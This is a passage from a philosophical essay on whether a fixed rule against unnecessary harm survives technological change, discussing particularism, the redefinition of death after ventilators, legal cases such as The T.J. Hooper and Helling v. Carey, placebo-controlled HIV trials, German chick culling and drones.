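New cases are central to the defence of principles in McKeever and Ridge's *Principled Ethics* (2006). They argue that a person of practical wisdom can judge a wide range of new situations reliably, and that she could not do this unless a limited number of considerations mattered and a limited number of enablers and defeaters affected them in regular ways. On their view, someone who has learned to track those regularities has grasped principles, even if she could not state them.

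Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith make a related argument about language, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts. The three philosophers argue that this would be impossible unless right acts had something in common for people to learn. Dancy replies that people may learn from typical examples instead. Someone who knows that birds typically fly and have feathers can recognise a penguin as a bird without knowing any feature that all birds share.

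The history of ether gives both sides some support. Surgeons adopted it quickly, which suggests that they already understood why preventing pain mattered, but they might have learned this from many painful operations, without a principle. Experienced surgeons at the same hospital then disagreed about chloroform for years. Some critics of McKeever and Ridge regard moral wisdom as a skill that covers many situations but can fail in a completely new one, and the disputes over chloroform fit this view.

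### A surgeon with a new tool

Whichever side of the dispute she takes, a surgeon who acquires a new keyhole instrument has to find out how well it works, what injuries it causes and how long it takes to learn. The dispute matters more for deciding whether she should commit to a rule before she starts.

Generalists recommend rules partly as a defence against *special pleading*, in which people sincerely misjudge their duties in their own favour. A surgeon who will lose patients to a rival unless she offers the new operation may easily persuade herself that she is ready. She will find this harder if she has already told her colleagues she will do her first 13 operations under supervision. Dancy's remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. Generalists doubt that people are honest enough with themselves for this to help much.

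Closer observation can also fail to reveal a risk or a harm because there is no visible sign of it. If each of a team's first 13 keyhole gallbladder patients had the 2.2% risk of a bile duct injury, about three in four teams would have completed all 13 operations without an injury, and so had no warning from their own patients. A doctor in 1980 could have watched a paralysed newborn closely during surgery and seen no sign of pain.

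A particularist can reply that a sensitive doctor also reads the research, and that an injury rate is a fact, not a moral principle. That is true, but the surgeon still needs a policy for her first 13 patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that explain why acts are right from principles that are useful to follow. A particularist could reject the first kind and still recommend supervision for beginners, although the encyclopedia reports no known defender of that combination.

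Particularists also worry that rules make people inflexible. For example, one surgeon might have kept hurrying after ether became available, and another might have kept using keyhole surgery for cervical cancer after 2018 because she had a rule of always making the smallest cut. Both would have changed course if they had applied the general rule against unnecessary harm, so this worry applies mainly to derived rules that people keep following after the facts have changed.

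According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much research in other fields suggests that rules outperform expert judgement, which offers generalists some encouragement. But the review of studies that the encyclopedia cites compares ways of making predictions. A surgeon who uses a formula to predict which patients will bleed must still decide how much bleeding is worth risking to avoid a scar.

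Rules may also help the patient. Generalists argue that shared principles make people more predictable and let them hold one another to account. Dancy thinks people can predict one another well enough without principles, and a particularist surgeon can explain afterwards why she used the new instrument. But a patient choosing a surgeon learns more from one who can say in advance when she would use it than from one who will decide when she sees him.

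## The view that technology changes moral concepts and values themselves

Some philosophers of technology think that new tools can change what words such as "harm", "risk" and "benefit" cover. On their view, tools affect what people count as a harm, who they think can suffer one, and whom they hold responsible for it.

### How tools reach moral ideas

*Technomoral change* is change in moral beliefs, concepts or practices that technology helps to bring about. In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (2013), the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra distinguishes between the "hard" and "soft" impacts of a technology. Hard impacts are measurable harms with an identifiable cause, such as a drug's side effects. Soft impacts are effects on people's relationships, norms and values, and they are easier to miss because people mostly follow moral routines without noticing them. A new technology can disturb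 a routine and start an argument. People may then settle into a new routine or go back to the old one.

Some technologies disturb a routine by showing people something new. When Swierstra was young, it was polite to offer guests a cigarette, but X-rays and cancer statistics have since made the gesture shocking. Other technologies give people new abilities. Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", and Swierstra adds that "can sometimes implies ought". For example, a woman who can't swim has no duty to save a drowning man, but she may acquire one if a boat becomes available.

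The fixed-principle view explains both examples easily, since the X-rays supplied a new fact and the boat supplied a new option. Swierstra's discussion of embryo testing makes a stronger case. Before doctors could test embryos for hereditary disease, the birth of a severely ill child was a misfortune nobody had chosen. Now parents at known risk who decline the test may have to justify themselves, although they are doing what such parents always did. Declining is now a choice, and people are held responsible for their choices in a way they aren't for bad luck. Doctors may be held responsible too. In 1996 the parents of Kelly, a severely disabled Dutch girl, sued a hospital because a gynaecologist had thought it unnecessary to examine the foetus, despite a family history of hereditary disease.

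The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek calls this kind of influence *moral mediation*, meaning that people form their moral judgments partly through what their tools let them see and do. His best-known example is ultrasound. A scan presents the foetus as a separate being with measurements of its own, some of which indicate possible disease. Parents can then see it as a patient and, where abortion is available, see a disability as something they could have prevented. People can still draw different conclusions from a scan. Someone who already believes that the foetus is a child with a right to life may leave the clinic more convinced of it.

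Olya Kudina and Verbeek studied Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in camera and display. At the time, the dominant definition of privacy was control over information about oneself. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) reports that the glasses led to other ideas of privacy alongside this one, concerning how people behave in public, communicate and form memories. Suppose a man feels watched while talking to someone who wears the glasses but records nothing. His privacy has been invaded if privacy includes being at ease in public, but not if it is only control over information, because he has lost none.

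### Six mechanisms

In 2023 John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra distinguished six ways in which technology changes moral beliefs and practices. The table gives an example of each and the part of the rule against unnecessary harm that it would affect.

| What technology changes | Example | Where this enters the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Mobile phones let people take calls anywhere, so anyone who wants to be unreachable has to explain why | The option set |
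| The costs of a choice | By some estimates, effective contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%, and sex outside marriage lost much of its stigma | Estimates of cost and harm |
| Who can have a relationship with whom | Modern transport lets a gay teenager leave a conservative village for a city with a large gay community; some people may befriend robots | The option set, but also who or what can suffer harm |
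| Burdens and expectations in a relationship | Washing machines shortened housework, and people came to expect women to have careers as well | What people owe one another |
| The balance of power in a relationship | Car buyers in the United States began to compare prices online, and salespeople became more honest | The options of the weaker party |
| Perception | Ultrasound shows parents an image of the foetus | What people recognise as a harm |

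Changes in options, costs and power alter the facts to which people apply the rule. Changes in perception go further, because they affect which facts people think matter. New relationships and new expectations are mixed cases. A new human friend is another person one can help or hurt, but building a robot companion doesn't settle whether anyone can hurt it. Danaher and Sætra trace new expectations largely to new options and lower costs, but an expectation can itself create a harm. For example, an employee who ignores an evening email lets her colleagues down only if they expected a reply.

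This sorting depends on how a change begins, but a change that begins with a new option can end with a new concept. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, discuss meat substitutes as a possible example. People who believe they have no good alternative to a practice may never ask whether it is wrong. A cheap and convincing substitute for pork would make much of the suffering of farmed pigs unnecessary, as the rule predicts. It might also lead people to count that suffering as a harm for the first time, which the rule does not predict.

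### The ventilator and the definition of death

For most of history, when a patient's brain stopped working, their breathing stopped too, and their heart soon after. Doctors could use any of these signs to declare death without deciding which one defined it. Mechanical ventilators, which came into use in the early 1950s, could keep the heart and lungs going after the brain had failed. In some of these patients, an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity that dates from the 1930s, showed no activity.

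Doctors did not know what to call such patients or what to do with them. Nickel and colleagues quote the neurologist C. Miller Fisher, who in 1955 said of comatose patients that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance. He replied that it was up to doctors to give "a clear and precise definition" of death. One American newspaper took him to mean that doctors could do everything possible to keep a patient alive, even after the heart had stopped, while another thought he meant that they could withdraw artificial means of reviving the patient.

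Organ transplantation made the question more pressing. When surgeons first transplanted a kidney successfully, in 1954, they could take it from a living donor, who needs only one. A donor cannot live without a heart, but organs are of little use if surgeons wait until every function of the donor's body has ceased. As Swierstra puts it, the donor had to be "dead enough, but not yet completely dead". At a symposium in 1966, experts from several fields could not agree on whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing so only to obtain organs. Surgeons transplanted the first human heart in 1967.

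In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for what became known as brain death. Its members had debated whether to offer criteria for irreversible coma, criteria for brain death or a new definition of death. They avoided suggesting that they were acting for the sake of transplantation, although some wanted criteria that would not impede it. Most doctors soon accepted the criteria, but critics have called them philosophically shallow and too concerned with the supply of organs.

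The bioethicist Robert Baker treats the ventilator as a case of *moral disruption*, in which a technology undermines established moral norms without clearly leading to new ones. *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty* (Nickel 2020) quotes his explanation. Doctors had sworn to do everything in their power for the sick, which they understood as preserving life, and now neither they nor the families knew whether that duty covered a body on a ventilator. In later work, Baker puts more weight on dissidents who set out to overturn an accepted morality. Nickel and colleagues think this emphasis leaves out the confusion that came first. The doctors of the 1950s were trying to work out what kind of case they faced, not choosing between moral theories or fighting for a cause.

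Doctors could not apply the rule against unnecessary harm without deciding whether such a patient was dead, since removing his heart would kill him if he was alive and do hardly any harm if he was dead. Better evidence could help answer some questions, such as whether patients with a flat EEG ever recovered. But a doctor who knew for certain that a patient would never regain any brain function would still have had to decide whether someone with a warm body and a beating heart was dead.

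One reading of what happened next supports the fixed-principle view. Nickel and colleagues quote earlier writers who point out that the norm about organs never changed. Surgeons still had to wait until a donor was dead, but the dead now included people whom the old definition would have counted as living. But keeping a norm's wording is a weak kind of stability, since a council could keep its "No vehicles in the park" sign and still let lorries in by redefining "vehicle".

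The committee might instead have discovered what death had always been, or settled a question that the old concept left open. The second seems closer to the truth because, as with Waismann's gigantic cat, nobody before ventilators had needed to say whether the heart or the brain mattered more. If so, the ventilator case is an example of specification, though an unusually deep one, because it added detail to the concepts "harm" and "dead", whereas the surgeons who disagreed about chloroform only had to settle how much risk was acceptable.

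### Whether moral uncertainty is itself a harm

Nickel asks whether a technology harms people simply by leaving them unsure of what is right. He defines a harm as a serious setback to someone's interests, so the discomfort of doubt does not count as harm on its own. On his *Harm Account*, moral uncertainty of this kind is always harmful. A mother who doesn't know whether she may let doctors turn off her son's ventilator cannot act well with confidence. She also doesn't know what to expect of the doctors, or whether to blame them afterwards.

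Two objections lead him to an alternative, the *Qualified Harm Account*. First, it seems odd to say that giving up a worse norm set anyone back. Most people now think it right to let doctors withdraw ventilation from patients who will never regain brain function, and organs from such patients have saved many lives. Second, careful doubt can be a virtue. On the new account, uncertainty is therefore harmless when it is part of a change for the better or expresses good moral deliberation.

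The exception for good deliberation has limits. Nickel imagines a doctor in 1975 who thinks hard about when to withdraw ventilation, and a family who have to think just as hard about the same question after their teenager is injured in a motorcycle crash. It would be strange to say that the doctor's doubts harm him, but not strange to say that the family's doubts harm them. Forcing a terrible decision on a family doesn't benefit them by giving them a chance to be wise, just as putting people in danger doesn't benefit them by giving them a chance to be brave.

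The exception for moral progress is harder to accept. While people are still arguing about a technology, it may not yet be settled whether the technology will turn out for the best, because they could come to use it in several ways. Nickel concedes that on the Qualified Harm Account the same doubt could be harmful at first and become harmless later. Two families facing the same decision a few years apart would notice no difference. The Harm Account avoids this result, and its supporters can answer the objection about progress by comparing the uncertainty to a surgical wound, which is a harm even when the operation succeeds.

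Nickel does not choose between the accounts, and he notes that both usually recommend reducing the uncertainty. Some philosophers propose general rules for acting under moral uncertainty, such as treating every option as permissible if each might be permissible and each might be wrong. Nickel replies that philosophers disagree about these rules even more than about the original question. Baker proposes that professions set norms early, which he thinks the American Medical Association failed to do for ventilators. If he is right, some of what families went through in those years was unnecessary harm in the ordinary sense, because doctors could have prevented it without giving up much.

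### Whether changed beliefs show changed obligations

Danaher and Sætra claim only that technology changes *social morality*, meaning what people believe about right and wrong and how they act on those beliefs. They leave open whether moral truth ever changes. Hopster and colleagues decline to say whether the changes they study were improvements. One of their cases shows why this caution is wise.

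Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with childcare, so in plough societies men did most of the farming and women did most of the work at home. Economists have found that the descendants of plough societies have less equal norms about women's roles today than the descendants of hoe societies, and that fewer women among them have paid jobs, own firms or sit in parliament. The effect is small, but it remains when the economists control for income, religion, family structure and other influences. If a technology could change what is right merely by changing what most people believe, the plough would have helped make it right to keep women out of parliament.

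People can also give up a practice for reasons that have little to do with its being wrong. British gentlemen once fought duels with swords, which took years of training. Hopster and colleagues suggest that pistols, which took less skill, opened duelling to businessmen and tradesmen, and that the practice fell out of favour once it no longer marked a man as a gentleman. The historian Robert Shoemaker disagrees, because most duellists in his London records were still gentlemen. But if Hopster and colleagues are right, snobbery helped to end a practice that critics had long opposed on moral grounds.

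Even a widespread practice may be poor evidence of what people believe. Ibo van de Poel's *Understanding value change* (2022) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's work on norms that people follow only because they think everyone else approves of them. For example, female genital cutting is common in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, although surveys find little support for it.

Technology sometimes changes obligations, as in the case of the drowning man and the boat, but an unchanged principle usually explains the change. Swierstra reports that most Dutch family doctors once discouraged contraceptives because unreliable ones led to unwanted pregnancies, and so to illegal abortions. When the pill arrived, a doctor who still aimed to prevent these had to recommend it. Swierstra himself denies that technomoral change implies relativism in any serious sense.

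To test whether concepts themselves change, we need a case in which the technology stays the same. Suppose two doctors, one in 1965 and one in 1970, each turned off the ventilator of a patient who had permanently lost all brain function. They had the same machines and options, but in 1968 a Harvard committee had proposed counting such patients as dead. Did the first doctor kill his patient while the second did not?

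On the fixed-principle view, either both doctors did wrong or neither did, though the first had less guidance. Anyone who thinks that the concept of death changed, and the wrong of killing with it, must say that the committee's report made the difference. That is hard to believe about the patients, since another week on the ventilator would have been worth the same to each of them, but easier to believe about their families. In 1965 a father might have thought that the doctor had killed his son, while in 1970 he could have begun to mourn a son who had already died. A new concept can therefore change the harms that depend on how people understand what is happening to them, such as betrayal, shame or the loss of privacy, but it is much less clear that it can change how bad pain is.

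Values may also change in a less dramatic way. Van de Poel notes that a society can acquire a new value, reinterpret an old one or give it more or less importance. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz thinks all cultures share ten basic values, so on his theory only their relative importance can change. Swierstra compares morality to a force field, in which most people feel the pull of the same values but not equally strongly. If they are right, technology mostly affects how people weigh one harm against another, which the rule against unnecessary harm already leaves largely open. Safer anaesthetics, for example, may have made people less willing to put up with pain of any kind. Such changes would explain why people specify the rule differently at different times, but not which weighting is right. Van de Poel thinks that philosophers still lack a systematic account of whether moral values themselves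 can change.

Sætra and Danaher have also warned against creating a separate ethics for each new technology. The history of brain death supports them, because the problem arose from several technologies together. Ventilators kept the body going, EEGs showed that the brain had stopped, and transplant surgery made the question of whether the patient was dead matter to others who needed organs. A hospital with a separate ethics for each technology would have had no common terms for discussing the patient.

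## Which alternatives count as available

Two people who agree on the facts about every tool in a hospital may still disagree about which ones a surgeon could have used, and so about which harms were unnecessary. The fixed-principle view works best if availability is a plain fact. If deciding what is available takes a moral judgement, whoever makes that judgement supplies some of the rule's content.

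### "Ought implies can"

According to the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually credit to Immanuel Kant, a person has a duty to do something only if she can do it. That is why we don't blame a surgeon for making a long incision in 1840, when keyhole surgery didn't exist yet.

The principle doesn't specify when a person must be able to act. Suppose the ship's surgeon ran out of anaesthetic because he sold it in the last port. Once the sailor is on the table, the surgeon can't give him any and so has no duty to, but he did have a duty not to sell it. People are often to blame for failing to do something they can't do now, because they could have acted differently earlier.

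The word "can" is also ambiguous. A woman who doesn't know the combination to a safe can turn the dial to the right numbers, but in the ordinary sense she can't open the safe. A surgeon treating stomach ulcers in 1975 was in the same position. He could have prescribed the two antibiotics, but he had no way of knowing that they might cure his patient. At least four senses of "available" should be distinguished.

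| Sense | The alternative is available only if | A case where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The tool exists somewhere | Keyhole instruments in 1840 |
| Reach | This agent can get it in time | A ship's surgeon who has run out a month from port |
| Affordability | The agent can pay for it | A clinic that can't buy a surgical robot |
| Knowledge | The agent could know that it works | Antibiotics for ulcers in 1975 |

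Ether in 1840 fails only the last test. Chemists had been making it for centuries, and people sometimes inhaled it for fun, but surgeons did not know it could make an operation painless. The invented figures for 1840 left anaesthesia out of the options, which is right only if an option must be something the surgeon could knowingly choose.

Whether an alternative that nobody knew about counts as available depends on whether we are judging the harm or the person who caused it. The man who lost half his stomach in 1975 may have suffered a harm that pills would have prevented. In that sense the harm was avoidable, but his surgeon did nothing wrong. The doctors who operated on paralysed newborns are harder to excuse, because somebody could have run the small fentanyl trial of 1987 years earlier. Whether somebody should have depends on how much checking a doctor owes a patient before risking severe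 pain, which we can't determine by listing the drugs that existed.

Affordability causes a different problem. Duthie, in *Limited Resources*, points out that many communities cannot afford simple sterilising equipment, let alone the surgical robot he uses himself. But "we can't afford it" often means "we would have to give up something else", and the rule already has a condition about acceptable cost. If price also decided which alternatives count as available, it would be counted twice, and a hospital could escape the rule by calling anything expensive unavailable. It is better to call a tool unavailable only when the agent could not pay for it at all, and to ask separately whether she should pay.

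### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the harbour of refuge at Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather. A gale struck the next day, and the last barge in each tow later sank off New Jersey, after its crew got off safely.

Four other tugs with similar tows had taken shelter at the breakwater that afternoon or evening. In his trial opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*, Coxe (1931) found that three of their masters had done so because of radio weather forecasts. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios of their own, but neither worked properly. One admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecasts, and the other that he quite likely would have.

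No statute required these tugs to carry a radio, but Coxe held that the owner had a duty to supply one, largely because he thought carrying one was almost a universal practice. A captain had testified that 90% of the tugs working that coast had sets.

The appeal court reached the same result for a different reason. Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, found "no custom at all". On much the same evidence, Coxe had included the radio sets that masters bought for themselves, while Hand counted only those that owners supplied, and only one company supplied any.

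Hand did not accept the lack of a custom as a defence, since a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. An adequate receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. The government broadcast forecasts twice a day, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges could hardly manoeuvre in a storm. Hand thought that usual practice is often good evidence of what care requires, but that courts must decide in the end.

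Radios were available to the owner in all four senses. Custom is not a fifth sense of availability, but it can be evidence about the other four, since a device that a whole trade avoids may have a fault outsiders don't know about. Timing also matters. Off the breakwater at midnight, neither master could hear the forecast, so neither had a duty to act on it. The owner's duty arose earlier, in port, when he could have fitted a working radio.

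### An eye test for patients under forty

Barbara Helling first saw two eye doctors in Washington State about short sight in 1959 and went back repeatedly from 1963. In October 1968 one of them measured the pressure inside her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost almost all her side vision. The doctor thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

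According to Hunter's (1974) majority opinion for the Supreme Court of Washington in *Helling v. Carey*, experts on both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because it was so rare in that age group. The doctors won at trial and on the first appeal, but the Supreme Court reversed and held them negligent as a matter of law. Hunter quoted Hand's remark about lagging trades and described the pressure test as simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive.

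The comparison with the tugs is weaker than it looks because glaucoma is so rare in younger patients. One of the doctors testified that it affected at most about one in 25,000 people under 40, and 2% to 3% of people over 40. To find one case, doctors would have to test roughly 25,000 younger patients but only 33 to 50 older ones. If a test took two minutes, finding one case among the younger patients would take more than 800 hours. A high reading also calls for further tests, so some healthy patients would have worried for nothing.

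Helling's doctors had the instrument, knew how to use it and could easily have afforded to use it on her, so the test was available. The disagreement was about acceptable cost, or how much testing is worth doing to save one person's sight. Hunter appealed to fairness, arguing that the one younger patient with the disease is "entitled to the same protection" as an older one. A doctor could accept every figure in the case and still reject this argument, because it is about what doctors owe to each patient.

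Justice Utter agreed that Helling should win but disliked the implication that her doctors were at fault, since they had taken all the precautions usual in their profession. He preferred *strict liability*, which makes someone pay for a harm without finding that he was careless. He reasoned that somebody had to bear the loss, and that it should not be an innocent patient when a simple test could have prevented the harm. On this approach, a harm can be called unnecessary without blaming anyone for it.

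### HIV trials in poorer countries

In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that zidovudine, an antiviral drug, cut the rate at which mothers passed HIV to their babies from about 25% to about 8%. The treatment began during pregnancy, included an infusion during labour and cost about $800 for each mother and child. Researchers then tested shorter, cheaper courses in Africa and Asia, and in many of these trials they gave the comparison group a placebo.

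Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe condemned these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They argued that researchers should compare the short course with the long one, which was already known to work. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, at the time called for every patient in a trial to have the "best proven" treatment. Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the two American agencies that funded much of the work, replied in the same journal that the women would have had no antiviral treatment outside the trial, because their countries could not afford the long course. They added that a placebo group would show most quickly whether the short course was better than nothing, which was what health ministries needed to know.

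Both sides could call their treatment the available one because they were thinking of different decision-makers. A poor country's health ministry could not buy the long course for every pregnant woman with HIV, but the American agencies could have bought it for the women in their own trials. Which options are available depends on who is choosing, so the ministry's poverty does not show that the researchers had no alternative.

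The placebo was unnecessary only if the long course could also have served the researchers' purpose equally well. If a short course had done worse than the long one in a direct comparison, researchers might not have known how much better it was than no treatment. Lurie and Wolfe thought that researchers could work this out from existing evidence. In 1998 a placebo trial in Thailand found that a short course halved transmission, and the agencies then stopped using placebos in other trials. The result helped later patients, but it can't show that a trial without placebos would have failed to find an effective short course.

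The argument that the women were no worse off than they would have been outside the trial would also excuse a pharmacist who carelessly gave a patient only part of a dose, since part of a dose is better than none. To use this argument to show that the researchers did no harm, their defenders need to show that the researchers owed the women no more than the women's own countries could provide.

### Male chicks and the arrival of a method

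Male chicks from breeds kept for laying eggs grow too slowly to be worth fattening for meat. German hatcheries killed about 45 million of them in 2012, shortly after they hatched. German law forbids causing an animal pain, suffering or harm "without reasonable cause", and in December 2013 a local authority ordered one hatchery to stop the killing from January 2015.

The hatchery challenged the order and won in two lower courts. According to the final judgment, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Untersagung des Tötens männlicher Küken* (2019, in German), the hatchery argued that hatcheries worldwide had killed male chicks for more than fifty years. The authority replied that the method treats half the animals as waste.

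In June 2019 Germany's highest administrative court also found for the hatchery, but it allowed the killing to continue only for a transitional period. The Federal Administrative Court's *The killing of male chicks will only remain permissible for a transitional* (2019), a press release with an English translation of the judgment, explains that saving money is not in itself a reasonable cause for the killing. By "current ethical values", the chicks' interests outweigh those of the hatcheries. The court allowed the transitional period because methods for finding the sex of a chick inside the egg were likely to be available soon. Without that period, hatcheries would have to build facilities for rearing male chicks and then, probably shortly afterwards, convert again to the new methods.

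The court condemned the killing of male chicks even though the main alternative open to hatcheries was to rear them at great expense. The prospect of a cheaper alternative only postponed the date on which the killing had to stop. The judgment is therefore stricter than some summaries of it. For example, in an answer printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, the government said that the killing becomes unlawful as soon as hatcheries have workable alternatives, and that the court had confirmed this.

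Oddly, this means that the new method counted in favour of the killing while it was still being developed. If it had been thirty years off, hatcheries could not have used it to justify waiting. This makes sense under the rule because a hatchery chooses between courses of action that unfold over time. Converting twice costs more than waiting and converting once, and the extra money would prevent killing for only a short period. The argument gets weaker the longer the wait, and a hatchery could abuse it by repeatedly promising that the method is a year away. The court left the authorities to keep checking the methods' progress.

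It also distinguished a method that exists from one a hatchery can use. When the lower court ruled in 2016, egg-sexing did not yet work under real conditions and so was not "actually available". Shops were selling eggs from one such process by November 2018. In another answer printed by the Deutscher Bundestag before the ruling, the government judged that the process could fit into a hatchery's routine, but noted the company's estimate that other hatcheries could not get it until 2020. A hatchery owner in early 2019 could therefore have known that the method worked without being able to get it.

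The German parliament banned the killing of chicks from 1 January 2022. According to Bundestierärztekammer (2022), an article from the federal chamber of veterinary surgeons, the law as passed also restricted egg-sexing, and from 2024 nobody was to use it to end an embryo's life from the seventh day of incubation onward. An alternative has to do less harm than the act it replaces, so once hatcheries could destroy eggs instead of chicks, legislators had to decide when an embryo becomes capable of being harmed.

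### A duty to adopt

Owners who neglect a cheap radio and hatcheries that wait for a better machine raise the question of whether people must adopt new tools as they appear. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that armed forces have a duty to use remotely controlled drones. He relied on what he calls the *principle of unnecessary risk*, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. If one person orders another to achieve a good goal, then, other things being equal, the person giving the order must choose a means that does not risk the other's life, unless that risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could. The means must also not violate justice or make the world worse.

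If a drone can carry out a justified attack as well as a manned aircraft can, commanders should use the drone, because risking a pilot would achieve nothing. This principle is close to the rule against unnecessary harm, but it concerns risk, and it protects the person ordered to carry out the attack. It makes adopting the drone a duty, though many people would consider it only a sensible purchase.

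Some critics of drones argue that soldiers ought to accept risk, and the political philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must be willing to accept some danger to protect civilians. But a drone can fly lower and slower than a manned aircraft, which may help its operators tell fighters from bystanders. As Olsthoorn points out, if drones reduce the danger to both pilots and civilians, insisting on manned aircraft would put civilians at risk just to prove the pilots' courage.

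A better objection is that drones change which attacks happen. In his *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, a book edited by Strawser, McMahan (2012) notes that such weapons appeal to democratic leaders whose citizens are unwilling to die for aims that may not be worth it. Governments have used drones in countries where they would not have sent manned aircraft. Suppose each manned raid kills two bystanders and each drone raid kills one. If owning drones leads a government to order thirty drone raids instead of ten manned ones, thirty bystanders die instead of twenty, even though each raid does less harm.

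Strawser can answer that his principle covers only justified attacks, so the extra raids fall outside it if they are wrong. That answer works for a commander who has already settled on a justified attack and has both aircraft available, but it doesn't defend a general duty to buy drones, because a government that buys them can foresee how it will use them. Whether there is a duty to adopt a tool depends on everything people will probably do with it, so the argument for buying drones then rests mostly on Strawser's conditions about justice and making the world worse.

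### A duty to invent

Nobody can have a duty to use a tool that doesn't exist, but people may have a duty to look for one. Lockhart (1996), in *Technological Fixes for Moral Dilemmas*, gives an argument for a duty to look. He defines a moral dilemma as a decision in which every option is seriously objectionable, and gives general anaesthesia as an example of a technology that prevents such dilemmas. Once surgeons had it, they no longer needed to decide whether the pain of an operation outweighed its benefits.

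Lockhart asks the reader to judge whole courses of action as well as single acts. He thinks it makes more moral sense to choose a wrong act that will lead to 10,000 right ones than a right act that will lead to 10,000 wrong ones, so he concludes that people should follow the standard for courses of action when it conflicts with the standard for single acts.

"Ought implies can" seems to rule out such a choice. If the right act is always possible, then a course of only right acts is possible too, and that must be the best one. Lockhart accepts this but replies that real people won't follow that course, because they sometimes knowingly do wrong and are often unsure what is right. Both are more likely in a dilemma, so people who want to act well over a lifetime should try to face fewer dilemmas and generally support technologies that prevent them. He applies this to research on slowing human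 ageing, which he hopes would spare families many terrible decisions about old people's care.

Lockhart speaks more of good reasons to develop such technologies than of a strict duty to do so. But if people ought to follow the best course of action they realistically can, and that course includes research, then they ought to do the research.

However, Lockhart's argument oddly emphasizes the dilemmas that a technology prevents. The main reason to look for an anaesthetic in 1840 was the patient's pain, and the surgeon's difficult decision mattered much less. A muscle relaxant that kept a newborn still may have made an operation easier for the surgeon, yet the baby could have been in just as much pain. Anaesthesia also created new dilemmas, such as the one over chloroform. Lockhart allows a technology's benefits to count alongside the dilemmas it prevents, but in surgery the benefits seem to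 be nearly the whole reason for developing it.

A duty to invent follows more simply if research counts as one of the options people have now. In 2008 the German government began funding research on egg-sexing. If a programme had a one-in-ten chance of ending the killing a year sooner, the expected benefit would be 4.5 million chicks spared, at the 2012 rate. The government can weigh that benefit against the programme's cost like any other. The duty is compatible with "ought implies can" because it is a duty to try, and a government can try without knowing whether it will succeed.

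Such a duty would need limits, since there is no end to the harms that research might prevent. A single surgeon in 1840 had little chance of discovering anaesthesia by looking for it. A government or a large company can often do more, but it has to choose what to fund, because money spent on one project is not available for another. Duthie compares a refinement to a surgical instrument that slightly improves results with a cheaper water filter that could help whole continents.

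### What each view must say about the cases

Defenders of the fixed principle can welcome Hand's opinion because it based the owner's duty on cheap receivers and the danger at sea, regardless of what other owners were doing. They can also treat it as a matter of fact whether an alternative exists, whether it is within reach and what is known at the time. But they must add that there is a correct answer to how much a doctor should have found out and how much testing is justified to protect one patient's sight, even where courts and doctors disagree. On the chicks, they have to say either that the killing was already wrong in 1972 and hardly anyone noticed, or that the judges were reporting German values rather than discovering what morality requires.

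People who think the rule against unnecessary harm is incomplete until practices specify it expected judges to fill gaps, such as how long a hatchery's transitional period should last. But in *Helling* a profession had already specified the rule, with a clear age limit and a reason for it, and a court overruled the profession. People who hold this view must therefore explain whose specification counts when a profession and a court disagree.

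Hand's opinion also suits particularists quite well, because he offered no formula and confined his reasoning to tugs with heavy coal barges, "whatever may be said as to other vessels". The chick ruling suits them less, because the Federal Administrative Court wanted one transitional period for all hatcheries. It reasoned that a strict local vet could otherwise put one hatchery out of business while its rivals carried on. A particularist can accept a common deadline as useful, but she can't arrive at it by looking at each hatchery separately.

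The chick ruling gives little support to the view that technology changes moral concepts. The judges openly relied on today's values, but those values had changed before the technology did. German legislators strengthened animal protection in 1986 and put it in the constitution in 2002, long before any hatchery could tell a chick's sex in the egg, and the judges found that criticism of the killing had led people to develop the alternatives. Technology may have played an earlier part, because specialised breeding, which took off in the 1960s, produced the unwanted chicks. Even so, the concept of harm hardly changed. The 1972 law already protected an animal's life as well as its comfort, so killing a chick already counted as harming it. The change was in how much that harm weighed against the price of eggs.

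## Whether the rule can still judge the practices it depends on

The German judges who condemned the killing of male chicks relied on the values of their time. If Germans had cared less about chicks, the same reasoning might have favoured the hatcheries. The rule against unnecessary harm seems open to a similar complaint, because which harms count as unnecessary depends partly on a society's tools and practices. A society might therefore make its own harms "necessary" and leave its critics with no grounds for objecting.

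### Variation and relativism

People often call it relativism when an act is right in one place and wrong in another. In *What is Moral Relativism?*, Gilbert Harman (1978) defends relativism but defines it more strictly. His definition requires two people who are both subject to some moral demands, one of whom is subject to a demand that does not apply to the other. There must also be no more basic moral demand on both of them that explains the difference, given their situations.

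Surgery in 1840 and surgery today do not meet this definition. A surgeon today must use an anaesthetic and a surgeon in 1840 did not have to, but the same demand to avoid unnecessary harm applies to both and explains the difference.

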